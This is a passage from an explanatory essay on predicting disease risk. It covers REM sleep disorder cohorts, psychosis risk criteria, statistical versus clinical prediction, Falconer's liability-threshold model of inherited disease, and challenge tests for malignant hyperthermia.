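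Neither study had a comparison group. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Progression of Motor and Cognitive Functions in Isolated REM Sleep Behavior Disorder*, followed 133 patients in Hong Kong and 101 people of similar age and sex without the sleep disorder. After 13 years, the estimated risk was 79.5% for the patients and 16.1% for the others. Among people still healthy at any given time, patients were about 9.6 times as likely as the comparison group to be diagnosed. Because only five people in the comparison group fell ill, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 3.8 to 23.8. All five had vascular, mixed or unspecified dementia, and none developed any of the three alpha-synuclein diseases, so Zhou and colleagues could not calculate a ratio for those diseases alone.

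*Longitudinal Studies of Sleep Disturbances in Parkinson's Disease* (Xu, Anderson and Pavese, 2022) summarises an older study of 93 patients in Montreal. The risk at five years was about the same as in the Hong Kong study, but from ten years on it was much lower than in any of these studies.

| Cohort | Patients | Risk at 5 years | Risk at 10 years | Latest estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barcelona (Iranzo and colleagues) | 174 | 33.1% | 75.7% | 90.9% at 14 years |
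| 24 centres (Postuma and colleagues) | 1,280 | 31.3% | 60.2% | 73.5% at 12 years |
| Hong Kong (Zhou and colleagues) | 133 | 17.9% | 55.6% | 79.5% at 13 years |
| Montreal, older study (Xu and colleagues) | 93 | 17.7% | 40.6% | 52.4% at 12 years |

### Why the estimates differ

Doctors find more disease when they examine patients more closely. Many patients do not notice their early symptoms, and in the older Montreal study some had only ordinary clinical follow-up. Postuma and colleagues point out that when the same centre later restricted its analysis to patients whom specialists had examined systematically, the estimated five-year risk rose from 18% to 47%. The Barcelona doctors saw their patients every three to 12 months, but the Hong Kong team saw theirs only every 18 to 24 months, which probably delayed some diagnoses. Zhou and colleagues also suggest that the disease may take a different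 course in different ethnic groups, but they cannot separate this from the differences in method with their data.

The studies also counted different outcomes. In Barcelona, 12 of the 65 diagnoses were mild cognitive impairment, a decline in memory or thinking mild enough that a person can still manage daily life. The older Montreal study did not count it. Iranzo and colleagues defend including it because, in people with this sleep disorder, it often develops into dementia with Lewy bodies or Parkinson's disease. Including it is reasonable, but it makes the date of diagnosis earlier, and a few of these patients might never have developed dementia or Parkinson's disease.

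The patients in these studies may not be typical of people with the disorder. Those in Barcelona had sought help from a specialist sleep centre, often because a bed partner had noticed something wrong, whereas most people who act out their dreams never see a doctor about it. If the people who don't seek help have milder or more recent symptoms, their risk over the next ten years may be lower. Selection can also make the risk look lower than it is. In the multicentre study, the risk was lower in the first two years than afterwards, possibly because doctors were reluctant to enrol patients who already seemed close to a diagnosis.

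The late estimates depend on few people. None of the 130 Barcelona patients diagnosed after March 2003 had been followed for more than ten years, so the Barcelona estimates beyond ten years come from the first 44. The Hong Kong comparison group shows how much this can matter, since five diagnoses among 101 people produced an estimated risk of 16.1% at 13 years. The studies in the table also overlap, because the multicentre study included 202 patients from Barcelona and 154 from Montreal. Its agreement with the Barcelona figure at five years is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement between separate studies would be.

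Iranzo and colleagues treated patients who died without a neurological diagnosis as if they had dropped out of the study. The 90.9% is therefore an estimate of how many patients would develop one of these diseases if nobody died of something else first. This is useful for judging how many have the disposition, because a patient who died of a heart attack may still have been developing Parkinson's disease. But a 69-year-old patient can expect a lower chance of living to develop one of these diseases.

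The sleep disorder is an unusually strong sign even by the lower estimates. Postuma and colleagues gave it a likelihood ratio of 130 in their calculations of individual risk. If 2% of people of a certain age were in the early stages of Parkinson's disease, a confirmed diagnosis of the sleep disorder would raise the probability to about 73%. The diagnosis is much less useful for predicting what form the illness will take. In the multicentre study, 56.5% of those who fell ill developed parkinsonism first and 43.5% developed dementia first. The two groups had similar results on most tests at the start of the study, but differed on tests of thinking, colour vision and fine movement.

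Other signs help predict who will fall ill soon. Patients with a poor sense of smell were diagnosed at 2.6 times the rate of the others, and patients with slight abnormalities of movement at about three times the rate. Only 29% of patients had both signs, but 15.7% of those fell ill each year. Researchers testing a preventive drug therefore have to choose between a large group in which illness comes slowly and a small group in which it comes sooner, a difficulty that *Prodromal Parkinson's disease* also describes.

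### Why a strong sign can miss most future patients

Most people with a sign can go on to fall ill even though most people who fall ill never had the sign. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 older people have the sleep disorder, and 80 of them later develop Parkinson's disease or a related dementia. If another 240 people without the sleep disorder also develop one of these diseases, then 80% of the people with the disorder fell ill, but they make up only a quarter of everyone who did.

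The real proportion for Parkinson's disease may be close to this. In two German studies that Xu and colleagues review, only 25% of newly diagnosed Parkinson's patients had the sleep disorder. In one of them, the figure rose to 52% six years later, so many patients develop it after the disease has become obvious. *REM sleep behavior in Parkinson disease* (Baumann-Vogel, Hor and colleagues, 2020) reports it in 77% of 540 patients at a Zurich hospital. Using 77% as the sign's sensitivity would greatly overestimate how many cases it could predict, because the sleep disorder can predict Parkinson's only if it starts before the disease is obvious. Similarly, in the studies of multiple system atrophy that Giannini and colleagues collected, most patients had the sleep disorder at some point, but it came before the other symptoms in only 10% to 60% of them.

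The sleep disorder is also hard to find, because a firm diagnosis requires a night in a laboratory, where technicians film the sleeper and record brain and muscle activity. In *Prevalence of idiopathic REM sleep behavior disorder in the Spanish community*, Mayà, Qi Ye and colleagues tried a cheaper first step, asking 332 people aged 60 or over at a Barcelona health centre a single screening question. Thirty-three answered yes, and 20 of them agreed to a night in the laboratory. Sixteen of the 20 did not have the disorder. Of these, ten had sleep apnoea, in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep, four had a disorder that makes the limbs jerk, and two slept normally. Because only about 1% of older people have the sleep disorder, even a fairly good question will pick out more people without it than with it.

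### A weaker sign: the high-risk state for psychosis

Psychiatrists look for a comparable early sign of psychosis, a condition in which people have delusions or hallucinations that they take for reality. They classify someone as at clinical high risk mainly because of milder or briefer versions of these symptoms, such as occasionally hearing a voice but doubting that it is real. Salazar de Pablo, Radua and colleagues pooled 130 studies of 9,222 such people in *Probability of Transition to Psychosis in Individuals at Clinical High Risk* (2021). About 15% had developed psychosis after one year, 19% after two years, 25% after three, and 28% after more than four.

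For the first three years, these risks are higher than those for the sleep disorder, which Postuma and colleagues put at 10.6% after two years and 17.9% after three. Later, the risk of psychosis levels off, so most people in the high-risk state never become psychotic, but patients with the sleep disorder continue to fall ill year after year. Results from only the first three years would therefore have wrongly suggested that the high-risk state carries the greater long-term risk.

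The high-risk state also adds less information than a risk of 25% suggests. In *At Risk or Not at Risk?* (2015), Fusar-Poli and colleagues found that the interviews psychiatrists use to identify this state had a sensitivity of 96% but a specificity of only 47% among people whom doctors had referred to specialist services. This gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.8. In *The Dark Side of the Moon* (2016), Fusar-Poli and colleagues estimated that about 15% of everyone referred to these services went on to develop psychosis. By Bayes' rule, meeting the criteria raises that 15% to about 24%, and failing to meet them lowers it to between 1% and 2%. The interview is therefore much better at ruling out later psychosis than at predicting it. Most of the 24% reflects the doctors' decision to refer these patients, so someone from the general population who met the same criteria would be at much lower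 risk.

This kind of screening also misses most future patients, mainly because few reach a clinic in time. Ajnakina and colleagues (2017) looked back at people with a first episode of psychosis in south London and found that only about 4% had come through the local service for people at high risk.

### Clinical and statistical prediction

A patient's history usually gives a doctor dozens of signs of different strengths. She can weigh them in her head or combine them with a formula. Meehl compared the two approaches in his book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). He collected about 20 studies in which clinicians and a statistical rule predicted the same outcomes, such as whether students would pass a course or whether prisoners on parole would reoffend. In all but one, the rule did about as well as the clinicians or better.

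Later evidence supports Meehl, though the advantage of rules is smaller than people sometimes claim. Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction*, examined 136 studies and found that rules were about 10% more accurate than clinicians on average. Depending on the analysis, rules were clearly better in 33% to 47% of the studies and clinicians in 6% to 16%. In the rest, the two were about equally accurate.

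One reason is that a formula always gives the same answer from the same data, whereas a tired or hurried clinician may not. Clinicians also tend to give too much weight to a vivid detail and too little to the base rate, and they seldom find out what happened to the people they judged. Meehl was comparing ways of combining information, and some of the information used in the rules came from clinicians' own observations, so this doesn't mean that a formula could replace clinicians as observers.

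Meehl also described a case in which anyone should overrule the formula. Suppose an equation gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, and then his doctor mentions that he has just broken his leg. He probably won't go, but the equation has no term for broken legs because they were too rare in the data. The danger is that clinicians find such exceptions too often. If they overrule the formula whenever a patient seems special, they give up the consistency that made it more accurate than their own judgment.

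### Delphi-2M and the prediction of whole disease histories

Shmatko, Jung and colleagues (2025) extended statistical prediction to more than 1,000 diseases at once in *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*. Their model, Delphi-2M, estimates a person's future risk of each disease. It is a transformer, the type of neural network used in chatbots, but it processes medical events instead of words.

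The researchers turned each person's record into a list of diagnoses with the person's age at each one, and added sex, body weight, smoking, drinking and, where it applied, death. Delphi-2M uses the list so far to calculate a rate for every possible next event. These rates determine which event is likely to come next and how soon. A researcher can draw one event at random according to the rates, add it to the list and repeat. This produces one plausible future for that person, and averaging over many such futures gives the risk of a disease over the next 10 or 20 years.

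Shmatko and colleagues trained the model on about 400,000 volunteers in UK Biobank, a large British health study, and tested it on others from the same study. They measured its accuracy with the AUC, the probability that someone who goes on to develop a disease received a higher risk score than someone who does not. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The average AUC across diseases was about 0.76, and it fell to about 0.70 for predictions ten years ahead. They then applied the unchanged model to the records of 1.9 million people in Denmark, where the average was about 0.67.

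These results are useful for a model built without any information about how diseases work, and for many diseases it did about as well as formulas designed for each one alone. For diabetes, however, a single blood test that reflects average blood sugar over recent months predicted better than the whole medical history. An AUC of 0.76 also doesn't account for the base rate. A model can rank people well for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, and nearly everyone near the top of its ranking will still not get it.

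The training data limit what the model can learn. People who volunteer for UK Biobank are healthier and better off than the British population as a whole. They generally joined between the ages of 40 and 70, so the data contain no deaths at younger ages. Some participants' diagnoses came mainly from hospitals, while others had fuller records from their family doctors, and the model learned these differences. For example, it gave people with hospital records a higher risk of blood poisoning, partly because doctors diagnose it in hospitals. Shmatko and colleagues warn against reading the model's associations as causes.

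### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

Caruana and colleagues (2015) describe a more dangerous example in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. In the 1990s, researchers trained several computer models on hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so doctors could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. One model produced rules that people could read, including a rule that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death.

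Doctors know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but in the hospitals' records, pneumonia patients with asthma died less often than other pneumonia patients. This was because the hospitals had usually sent them straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked very well. The rule correctly predicted what would happen under this practice. If doctors had used it to send people with asthma home, it would have become false, and some patients would probably have died.

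The patients with asthma were more likely than others to die of pneumonia without intensive care, but nearly all of them received it, so the records rarely showed what would have happened otherwise. More records from the same hospitals would not have helped, because those patients would have been treated the same way. Applying Bayes' rule would not reveal the problem, since the rule assumes that the next patient will meet the same conditions as the patients in the records.

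The most accurate of the 1990s models was a neural network, with an AUC of 0.86 against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method. The researchers decided not to use it on patients. They could have corrected what it had learned about asthma, but they could not see what else it had learned, which might have included similar errors. Caruana and colleagues later built a model for 14,199 pneumonia patients that lets a doctor inspect each feature's contribution separately. It too linked asthma to a lower risk of death, and it did the same for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, probably for similar reasons. A doctor can delete or change a feature's contribution, but only if she knows enough about the disease or the hospital to suspect that it is wrong.

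## Estimating a hidden liability from family histories

When a person shows no early signs, his relatives' histories may be the only warning, as with the family whose deaths revealed malignant hyperthermia, a dangerous reaction to certain anaesthetics. Many diseases that run in families are hard to interpret because they do not follow the simple ratios that a single gene usually produces. Falconer (1965), in *The inheritance of liability to certain diseases*, proposed a way to estimate the strength of the inherited tendency to such a disease using only the share of the population that has it and the share of patients' relatives who have it.

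Comparing relatives' risk with the usual risk is a misleading way to judge how strongly a disease is inherited, because the result also depends on how common the disease is. Falconer considered three diseases in which inheritance is equally important. Patients' parents, siblings and children have ten times the usual risk if the disease affects 0.1% of the population, five times if it affects 1%, and only twice if it affects 10%. The rarest disease would seem the most strongly inherited if we compared these ratios, but the least if we subtracted the usual risk from the relatives' risk.

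### The threshold model

Falconer supposed that everyone has some amount of liability to a disease, which nobody can observe directly. Liability includes both inborn susceptibility and outside circumstances, such as exposure to an infection. Everyone whose liability is above a threshold has the disease, and nobody else does. Falconer measured liability on a scale that gives it a normal distribution, the bell-shaped curve that people's heights roughly follow. The unit is the standard deviation, a measure of how far people typically are from the average.

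Patients' relatives have a higher average liability than the population, so more of them are above the threshold. If their liabilities are as spread out as everyone else's, the share of them who are ill determines how much higher their average is. Falconer's formulas are:

b = (x_g − x_r) / a

h² = b / r

Here x_g is the distance from the population's average liability up to the threshold, and x_r is the same distance for the relatives. The difference between the patients' average liability and the population's is a. The regression, b, is the fraction of the patients' extra liability that their relatives also have. The relatedness, r, is 1/2 for first-degree relatives (parents, siblings and children) and 1/4 for second-degree relatives such as grandparents, aunts and nephews. The result, h², is the heritability of liability, the share of the variation in liability due to genetic effects that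 add together.

Suppose 1% of the population and 10% of patients' first-degree relatives have a disease. In a normal distribution, 1% of people are more than 2.326 standard deviations above the average, and 10% are more than 1.282 above it. The relatives' average liability must therefore be 2.326 − 1.282 = 1.044 standard deviations higher than the population's. The top 1% of a normal distribution averages about 2.67, so the regression is 1.044 / 2.67 = 0.39. Dividing by 1/2 gives a heritability of about 0.78, without requiring any knowledge of the genes or bodily processes involved.

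The result can be used to predict risks that nobody has observed. Falconer imagined a woman whose sister has a son with a club foot, and who asks about the risk to her own future children. He estimated a heritability of 70% from the rates in closer relatives. That implies a risk of about 1 in 250 for her sons, compared with about 1 in 600 for boys in general.

The model also explained a puzzle about pyloric stenosis, a narrowing of the stomach's outlet in babies. It affected 0.5% of boys and 0.1% of girls, yet 17% of the male first-degree relatives of affected girls had it, compared with 5% for affected boys. Falconer reasoned that girls have a lower average liability, so an affected girl must be further above the average for her sex than an affected boy, and her relatives inherit more of that excess liability. His heritability estimates for the four combinations of patient's and relative's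 sex were 64%, 74%, 94% and 97%. He thought these agreed reasonably well, although the lowest and highest differ by about two and a half standard errors, which is a lot for chance alone.

The method is simple partly because it uses approximations. Smith (1970) pointed out that patients come only from the upper tail of the liability distribution, so their relatives' liabilities vary less than the population's and are skewed. J. H. Edwards had shown in 1969 how to avoid the errors from ignoring these effects by using the exact mathematics of two correlated normal variables. In the worked example, the exact calculation raises the regression to about 0.44 and the heritability to about 0.87. Falconer had expected the errors to be small, but in *The inheritance of liability to diseases with variable age of onset* (1967) he warned that his method was unreliable for twins.

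Small samples can matter more than the approximations. In Falconer's data on kidney stones, 36 of 1,437 relatives of patients had the disease, compared with 6 of 1,473 relatives of healthy people. He estimated heritability at 46%, with a standard error of nine percentage points, and most of that uncertainty came from having only six cases in the comparison group.

### A single gene that fits nearly as well

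Now suppose that a variant of a single gene causes the disease in the worked example. The variant is dominant, so one copy is enough to put someone at risk. Its penetrance is 20%, meaning that 20% of carriers ever develop the disease. If 5% of people carry the variant and nobody else gets the disease, 1% of the population is ill, as before.

A patient with one copy passes it on to half of their children. The other parent passes on a copy about 2.5% of the time, so about 51% of patients' children are carriers. A fifth of those carriers fall ill, which is 10.3% of all patients' children. Siblings have nearly the same risk. These figures ignore the 1% or so of carriers who have two copies, which makes little difference. Putting them into Falconer's formulas gives a heritability of about 0.80, even though this population has no normally distributed liability.

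The two explanations predict different risks for second-degree relatives. In the threshold model, halving the relatedness halves the regression, to about 0.196. The relatives' average liability is 0.52 above the population's, and about 3.6% of them are ill. In the single-gene model, a second-degree relative's chance of being a carrier is halfway between 51% and the population's 5%, or about 28%. A fifth of carriers fall ill, so the risk is about 5.6%. An investigator would need about 800 second-degree relatives for an 80% chance of detecting this difference, even if she knew the other figures exactly.

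The reason for the difference is clearer in a formula that J. W. James published in 1971, which Visscher and Wray (2015), in *Concepts and Misconceptions about the Polygenic Additive Model Applied to Disease*, use to compare genetic models:

K_R = K + cov_R / K

K is the risk in the population, and K_R is the risk to a given type of relative of someone who is ill. The covariance, cov_R, measures how much more often a person and such a relative are both ill than expected by chance. With one rare dominant variant, the extra risk roughly halves from first-degree to second-degree relatives, because second-degree relatives are half as likely to share the variant. In the threshold model, people fall ill because many small causes combine, and a distant relative seldom shares enough of them. The extra risk therefore falls faster, from 9 percentage points to less than 3.

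Data from identical twins distinguish the explanations even more clearly. *Multifactorial Models for Familial Diseases in Man* (Curnow and Smith, 1975) gives figures for schizophrenia, collected by Irving Gottesman and James Shields, that happen to be close to the worked example. The table compares these figures with the two models' predictions, using the exact method for the threshold model.

| Relative of a patient | Threshold model | One variant with 20% penetrance | Schizophrenia |
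|---|---|---|---|
| First-degree | 10% | 10.3% | 10% |
| Second-degree | 3.7% | 5.6% | 4.6% |
| Identical twin | 48% | 20% | 53% |

The figure for second-degree relatives is about halfway between the two predictions, but the figure for twins counts strongly against this variant. An identical twin of a patient would certainly carry it too, and so would have a 20% risk unless something else the twins shared made both of them ill. Inheritance can be strong even when the rate in twins is low. About a third of the identical twins of people with club foot had it too, and Curnow and Smith calculated that this was rather more than a heritability of 60% to 68% would produce.

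Rejecting one single-gene model does not rule out all of them. In a more general model, people with no copies, one copy and two copies of a gene variant each have their own risk. Several teams fitted this model to data on schizophrenia and found that more than one set of values worked reasonably well. In one set, everyone with two copies and 8% of those with one copy fell ill. James had shown that if one set of values fits, infinitely many do, because the model has four unknowns (the variant's frequency and the three risks) and the rates of disease in relatives can determine only three quantities.

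Computer simulations gave a similar result. Researchers generated family data from either a single-gene model or a threshold model, then tested whether the other model could fit the data. The single-gene model could usually fit data from the threshold model, except when the disease was rare and relatives' liabilities were highly correlated. The threshold model could not fit data from the single-gene model when the gene determined the disease almost completely. Data on more kinds of relatives can therefore rule out some mechanisms, but usually leave several others possible.

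Ankylosing spondylitis, an inflammatory disease of the spine, shows how this can mislead geneticists. It affected about 0.4% of people and 4% of patients' first-degree relatives. A 1967 analysis found that these figures fitted either a threshold model with a heritability of 70% or a dominant gene with a penetrance of 70% to 80%. In 1973, researchers found that 90% to 95% of patients had a particular variant of an immune-system gene, compared with about 5% of healthy people. Curnow and Smith concluded that the disease was largely due to one dominant gene with a penetrance of 8% in men and 1% in women, so both earlier accounts were badly wrong.

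When geneticists applied the threshold model to patients' second- and third-degree relatives, they had already found heritabilities above 100%, which are impossible. Cedric Carter, a geneticist who commented on Curnow and Smith's paper, said such results are to be expected when a single gene is responsible. But the estimates were very uncertain, and only a laboratory discovery settled the question.

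### Shared homes and the assumed normal curve

Relatives often share homes, meals and infections as well as genes. Falconer accepted that their shared environment could account for part or even all of the resemblance he measured. In the discussion of Curnow and Smith's paper, Edwards gave the extreme example of past infectious diseases, which ran strongly in families because people such as the Brontës coughed on one another. The method would have classed some of those infections as inherited.

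Adoption can separate the influence of biology from that of upbringing. Curnow and Smith describe a study of 33 adopted people with schizophrenia. Of their biological relatives, 13 of 150 (8.7%) also had the disorder, compared with 2 of 74 adoptive relatives (2.7%). For 33 adopted people without schizophrenia, the rates were 1.9% among biological relatives and 3.6% among adoptive relatives. This is good evidence that the resemblance comes mostly from biology, though it rests on few cases. Biological relatives also share more than genes, since a mother also provides the environment in the womb.

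Recent studies that use Falconer's approach differ in how they handle the environment that relatives share. *Familial coaggregation and shared familiality of functional and internalizing disorders* (2025) reports "familiality" instead of heritability because its method could not separate the effects of genes from those of a shared environment. *Familial co-aggregation and shared heritability* (2025) assumes that relatives' extra risk is entirely genetic, but checks whether close and distant relatives give consistent estimates. If shared homes were responsible for the extra risk, estimates from relatives who live apart should be lower.

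This check can fail because a single major gene has the opposite effect, raising the estimates from distant relatives. A disease with both a major gene and a strong effect of the home could therefore give consistent estimates and appear to be caused by many genes of small effect.

Critics also object that nobody has seen the normal curve. Falconer replied that normality is a choice of scale, since almost any smoothly varying quantity can be stretched or compressed into a normal curve. Curnow and Smith accept this for one person's liability, but point out that the method also assumes that relatives' liabilities are jointly normal, which is an empirical claim and could be false. B. V. Trimble tested this assumption in 1971 on about half a million records of birth weight, a measurable trait. He set thresholds at different weights, treated the babies beyond each one as "affected", and got significantly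 different correlations between relatives depending on the threshold. A similar test on lung tumours in mice gave consistent results.

Visscher and Wray reply that replacing the normal curve with the logistic curve, which epidemiologists commonly use, hardly changes the conclusions. They also reject the complaint that the model can't be tested. If geneticists knew every variant that affects a disease, they could calculate each person's risk and compare it with whether that person developed the disease. This is a good answer in principle, but the test can't be done with family histories alone.

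Family histories cannot show whether there is a threshold. Curnow and Smith describe a model in which the probability of disease rises smoothly with the part of liability that relatives share. It predicts exactly the same numbers of affected relatives as Falconer's threshold model, because one can treat the smooth rise as a sharp threshold blurred by influences that relatives do not share. They think the smooth version is biologically more plausible.

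A high heritability also does not limit what treatment can do, because it describes the variation in one population under its present conditions. Falconer noted that a treatment or preventive measure outside the range of those conditions could still work, however high the heritability. According to Edwards, the statistician Karl Pearson had opposed immigration because he thought tuberculosis was highly heritable and feared it would spread, but the disease later became rare in Britain.

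### Real property or summary of the data

Liability may be something in each person, or it may only be a convenient way to describe how often relatives fall ill. Psychologists had already discussed the same question about concepts such as drive, habit and anxiety. MacCorquodale and Meehl (1948) argued that their colleagues were using two kinds of concept without distinguishing them.

An intervening variable only summarises a relation between things people can observe. Electrical resistance, for example, is just the relation between the voltage across a wire and the current through it, so anyone who accepts the measurements must accept that the wire has that resistance. A hypothetical construct, such as the electron, refers to a thing or process that nobody has directly observed. It has what the philosopher Hans Reichenbach called "surplus meaning", so claims about it can be false even if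 all the observations are correct. For example, the law relating a gas's pressure to its volume follows from the theory that gases consist of tiny moving particles, but nobody can deduce from the law that the particles exist.

MacCorquodale and Meehl compared intervening variables to Carnap's dispositional concepts, such as solubility. They accepted both intervening variables and hypothetical constructs but objected to shifting from one to the other. For example, psychoanalysts might introduce libido as a name for a person's sexual needs, then later explain symptoms by supposing that it flows or gets dammed up. MacCorquodale and Meehl thought a hypothetical construct should at least be compatible with what other sciences have found, and nothing in the nervous system resembles pipes full of fluid.

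Liability can refer to real causes or just summarise the data. A geneticist who wrote in 1967 that ankylosing spondylitis had a heritability of 70% was right if this meant only that the rates in first-degree relatives fitted Falconer's formula. Taking the same figure to mean that many small causes added up in each patient went beyond the data, and was wrong. *Deconstructing, reconstructing, preserving Paul E Meehl's legacy of construct validity* places this choice between real causes and "useful fictions" in a long tradition that includes Jeremy Bentham.

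Psychologists also needed a way to judge whether a test measures the hidden property it is supposed to. A test for selecting pilots can be checked against how well they later fly, but no single outcome defines anxiety or intelligence. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, called this the problem of construct validity and proposed judging a test by whether its scores fit a network of laws connecting the hidden property with observable behaviour and other properties. If anxiety makes people learn difficult tasks more slowly and a sedative reduces anxiety, people who score high on an anxiety test should learn such tasks more slowly, and their scores should fall after they take the sedative.

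When such a prediction fails, the test, the theory or the experiment may be at fault, and investigators need further evidence to tell which. Successful predictions are stronger evidence when they concern very different kinds of observation. Falconer's model passes a modest test of this sort when heritability estimates from brothers, cousins and twins agree, but these estimates all come from counts of sick relatives.

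In *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (2003), Denny Borsboom, Gideon Mellenbergh and Jaap van Heerden argued for treating latent variables as real properties. A latent variable is a quantity that a statistical model uses to explain why observed results are correlated. Psychologists, for example, use general intelligence to explain why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Researchers have recently applied such models to AI systems' test results too. Psychologists assume that an estimate of someone's intelligence can be mistaken and that different tests measure the same thing. Borsboom and colleagues argued that neither assumption makes sense unless there is a real property for the estimate to be mistaken about and for the tests to measure.

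*The Concept of Validity* (2004) argues that a test is valid for measuring a property only if the property exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. On this view, a test's fit into a network of laws is evidence that it is valid but does not make it valid. The paper adds that a model that explains differences between people may not describe any process within an individual. Similarly, a heritability of 0.78 does not mean that genes caused 78% of a particular patient's illness.

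An instrumentalist, who treats theories as tools for prediction, can reply that an estimate is "mistaken" if it differs from the one that many more observations would have given. This reply accounts for much of how psychologists talk, and it doesn't assume a hidden property. It is less convincing when they use a score to explain behaviour, because a summary of someone's test results cannot cause those results. But even if Borsboom and colleagues are right about what psychologists are committed to, their argument does not show that any particular latent variable exists.

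In *Is Psychometrics Pathological Science?* (2008), Joel Michell argued that psychologists assign numbers to properties such as intelligence without first testing whether those properties come in amounts at all. Falconer likewise assigned numbers to liability without such a test, taking the units from the normal curve he chose.

The same correlations can also arise without a common cause. *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (2006), by Han van der Maas, Conor Dolan and colleagues, describes a model in which separate mental abilities help one another grow. For example, a larger vocabulary makes it easier to learn from books. The abilities become correlated even though no general intelligence produces them. Borsboom later helped develop a similar account of mental disorders, in which insomnia causes tiredness and tiredness makes it hard to concentrate, so these symptoms occur together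 without an underlying depression that causes them all. This account and the common-cause account can predict the same pattern of symptoms but differ about treatment. If the symptoms cause one another, curing the insomnia should relieve the others, but if a common cause produces them, it may not.

Someone who only wants to predict how many relatives will fall ill under the same conditions can therefore leave the question open, but it matters for deciding which treatment to try or where to look for causes. Geneticists who thought the threshold model of schizophrenia was literally true expected to find many variants with small effects once their samples were large enough. Visscher and Wray report that a study of about 3,000 patients and 3,000 healthy people had found one place in the genome linked to the disease by 2009, and that larger studies had found more than 100 by 2014. These discoveries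 suggest that liability to schizophrenia is at least partly a real sum of small effects. But the same formula had also fitted ankylosing spondylitis, in which a single gene turned out to be the main cause.

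## Challenge tests and the case of malignant hyperthermia

A family history gives the same estimate for every relative of the same degree. If a woman carries a dominant variant, each of her children has a 50% chance of carrying it, but the family tree does not show which children do. A challenge test can distinguish between them because it shows how each child responds to the trigger or its substitute.

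In the glucose tolerance test for diabetes, the patient drinks a measured amount of sugar, and a nurse checks their blood sugar two hours later. To find Brugada syndrome, an inherited disorder that can stop the heart without warning, cardiologists inject a drug that blocks some of the heart's sodium channels and look for a characteristic pattern on the electrocardiogram. In both tests, doctors look for a milder response that usually goes with the disposition, so they don't have to bring on the illness itself.

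The sensitivity and specificity of a challenge test can be hard to measure. Investigators need people who certainly have the disposition, and often the only ones they can be sure of are those who have already shown it. They also need people who lack it, but someone who has never responded may never have been exposed to the trigger.

### Ten deaths in one family

People who react to an anaesthetic with malignant hyperthermia may otherwise seem healthy. The triggers are inhaled anaesthetic vapours, such as halothane and sevoflurane, and the injected muscle relaxant succinylcholine. During a reaction the muscles may stiffen, the heart races and body temperature can rise above 40°C. In the 1960s, 70% to 80% of patients died (Tsutsumi, Nagasaka and colleagues, 2026, *JSA guideline for management of malignant hyperthermia in 2025*).

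In 1960, the Australian doctors Michael Denborough and Richard Lovell described a 21-year-old man with a broken leg who was more worried about the anaesthetic than about the leg. Ten of his relatives had died under anaesthesia. They had received ether, so his doctors chose halothane, then a new drug. His heart began to race, his blood pressure fell, and he turned blue and became very hot. The anaesthetist stopped the halothane, the team cooled him, and he survived.

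The family history alone showed that something was wrong. Suppose that one anaesthetic in 1,000 killed the patient in those days, and that the family had received 100 anaesthetics between them. The expected number of deaths by chance would then be 0.1, so ten deaths could hardly be a coincidence. But because the deaths had occurred under ether, the doctors couldn't tell whether ether alone or all inhaled anaesthetics were dangerous for this family. They found out only when halothane nearly killed their patient.

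Denborough and his colleagues published a fuller account of the family in 1962. The deaths followed the pattern of a dominant gene, with one exception. A relative who must have carried the gene, given their place in the family tree, had been through a general anaesthetic unharmed. Penetrance was therefore incomplete, and a safe operation did not show that a relative lacked the disposition.

Relatives could protect themselves by avoiding the drugs, but if each had a 50% chance of carrying the gene, about half would be avoiding useful drugs unnecessarily. Giving them halothane to find out was too dangerous, so doctors needed a test that applied the trigger without putting the patient at risk.

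### Testing a strip of muscle

The stiffness suggested that the fault lay in the muscles. This made a safe test possible, because a surgeon can remove a piece of muscle and a laboratory can expose it to the drugs. Denborough reported in 1977 that small pieces of patients' muscle contracted much more strongly than normal in caffeine, halothane, succinylcholine or extra potassium, according to a gene summary hosted by Helmholtz Munich. Caffeine is useful in the test because it makes muscle cells release calcium, which makes the muscle contract.

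In today's contracture test, a surgeon takes a muscle sample, usually from the thigh, and technicians cut it into thin strips. They attach each strip to a force gauge in a warm bath and give it small electric shocks to check that it still twitches. They then add halothane to some baths and caffeine to others, raising the concentration step by step and recording how hard the muscle pulls. Muscle from a susceptible person tightens and stays tight at low concentrations that hardly affect healthy muscle.

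The laboratory has to decide how strong a pull counts as abnormal. In North America, a muscle strip counts as positive if it pulls with at least 0.7 grams of force in 3% halothane, or at least 0.3 grams in a weak caffeine solution. Laboratories that follow the European protocol call a patient susceptible if the muscle responds abnormally to either drug.

The European test has a sensitivity of 99% and a specificity of 94%, according to Hellblom, Soller and Samuelsson (2026), in *Malignant Hyperthermia in Sweden*. These figures come from a 1997 study of people who had survived severe reactions and unrelated people at low risk. By Bayes' rule, a positive result raises the probability that a carrier's child has inherited the susceptibility from 50% to about 94%, and a negative result lowers it to about 1%. For someone from the general population, where perhaps one person in 800 carries a variant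 that causes the disorder, a positive result would raise the probability of susceptibility to only about 2%. The North American version has a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 78%, so the probability for the carrier's child would be about 82% after a positive result and 4% after a negative one.

Sensitivity measured in people who had severe reactions may overstate how often the test detects the disposition in people with a weaker form of it. Their muscle may also respond less in the laboratory, and they are less likely to have had a reaction severe enough to qualify them for the study.

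The test also helps doctors interpret reactions that have already happened. Hellblom and colleagues used a Swedish registry that covers everyone investigated in the country since 1980. In 456 families, the first person investigated had apparently reacted to an anaesthetic and completed the tests. Doctors confirmed susceptibility in 288 of these people (63%) and ruled it out in the other 168. Many of the apparent reactions therefore probably had other causes, since fever or a racing heart during an operation can arise in many ways. When the only sign was a spasm of the jaw muscles, doctors confirmed susceptibility in 48 of 116 patients (41%).

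Symptoms and test results agreed best in the clearest cases. A standard scoring system rated the reactions of 30 surviving patients as "almost certain" to be malignant hyperthermia, and doctors confirmed susceptibility in all 30. It rated another 70 as "very likely", and 12 of those patients tested negative. If the test misses only one susceptible person in 100, it should have missed about one of the 70, so most of the 12 probably had reactions with another cause.

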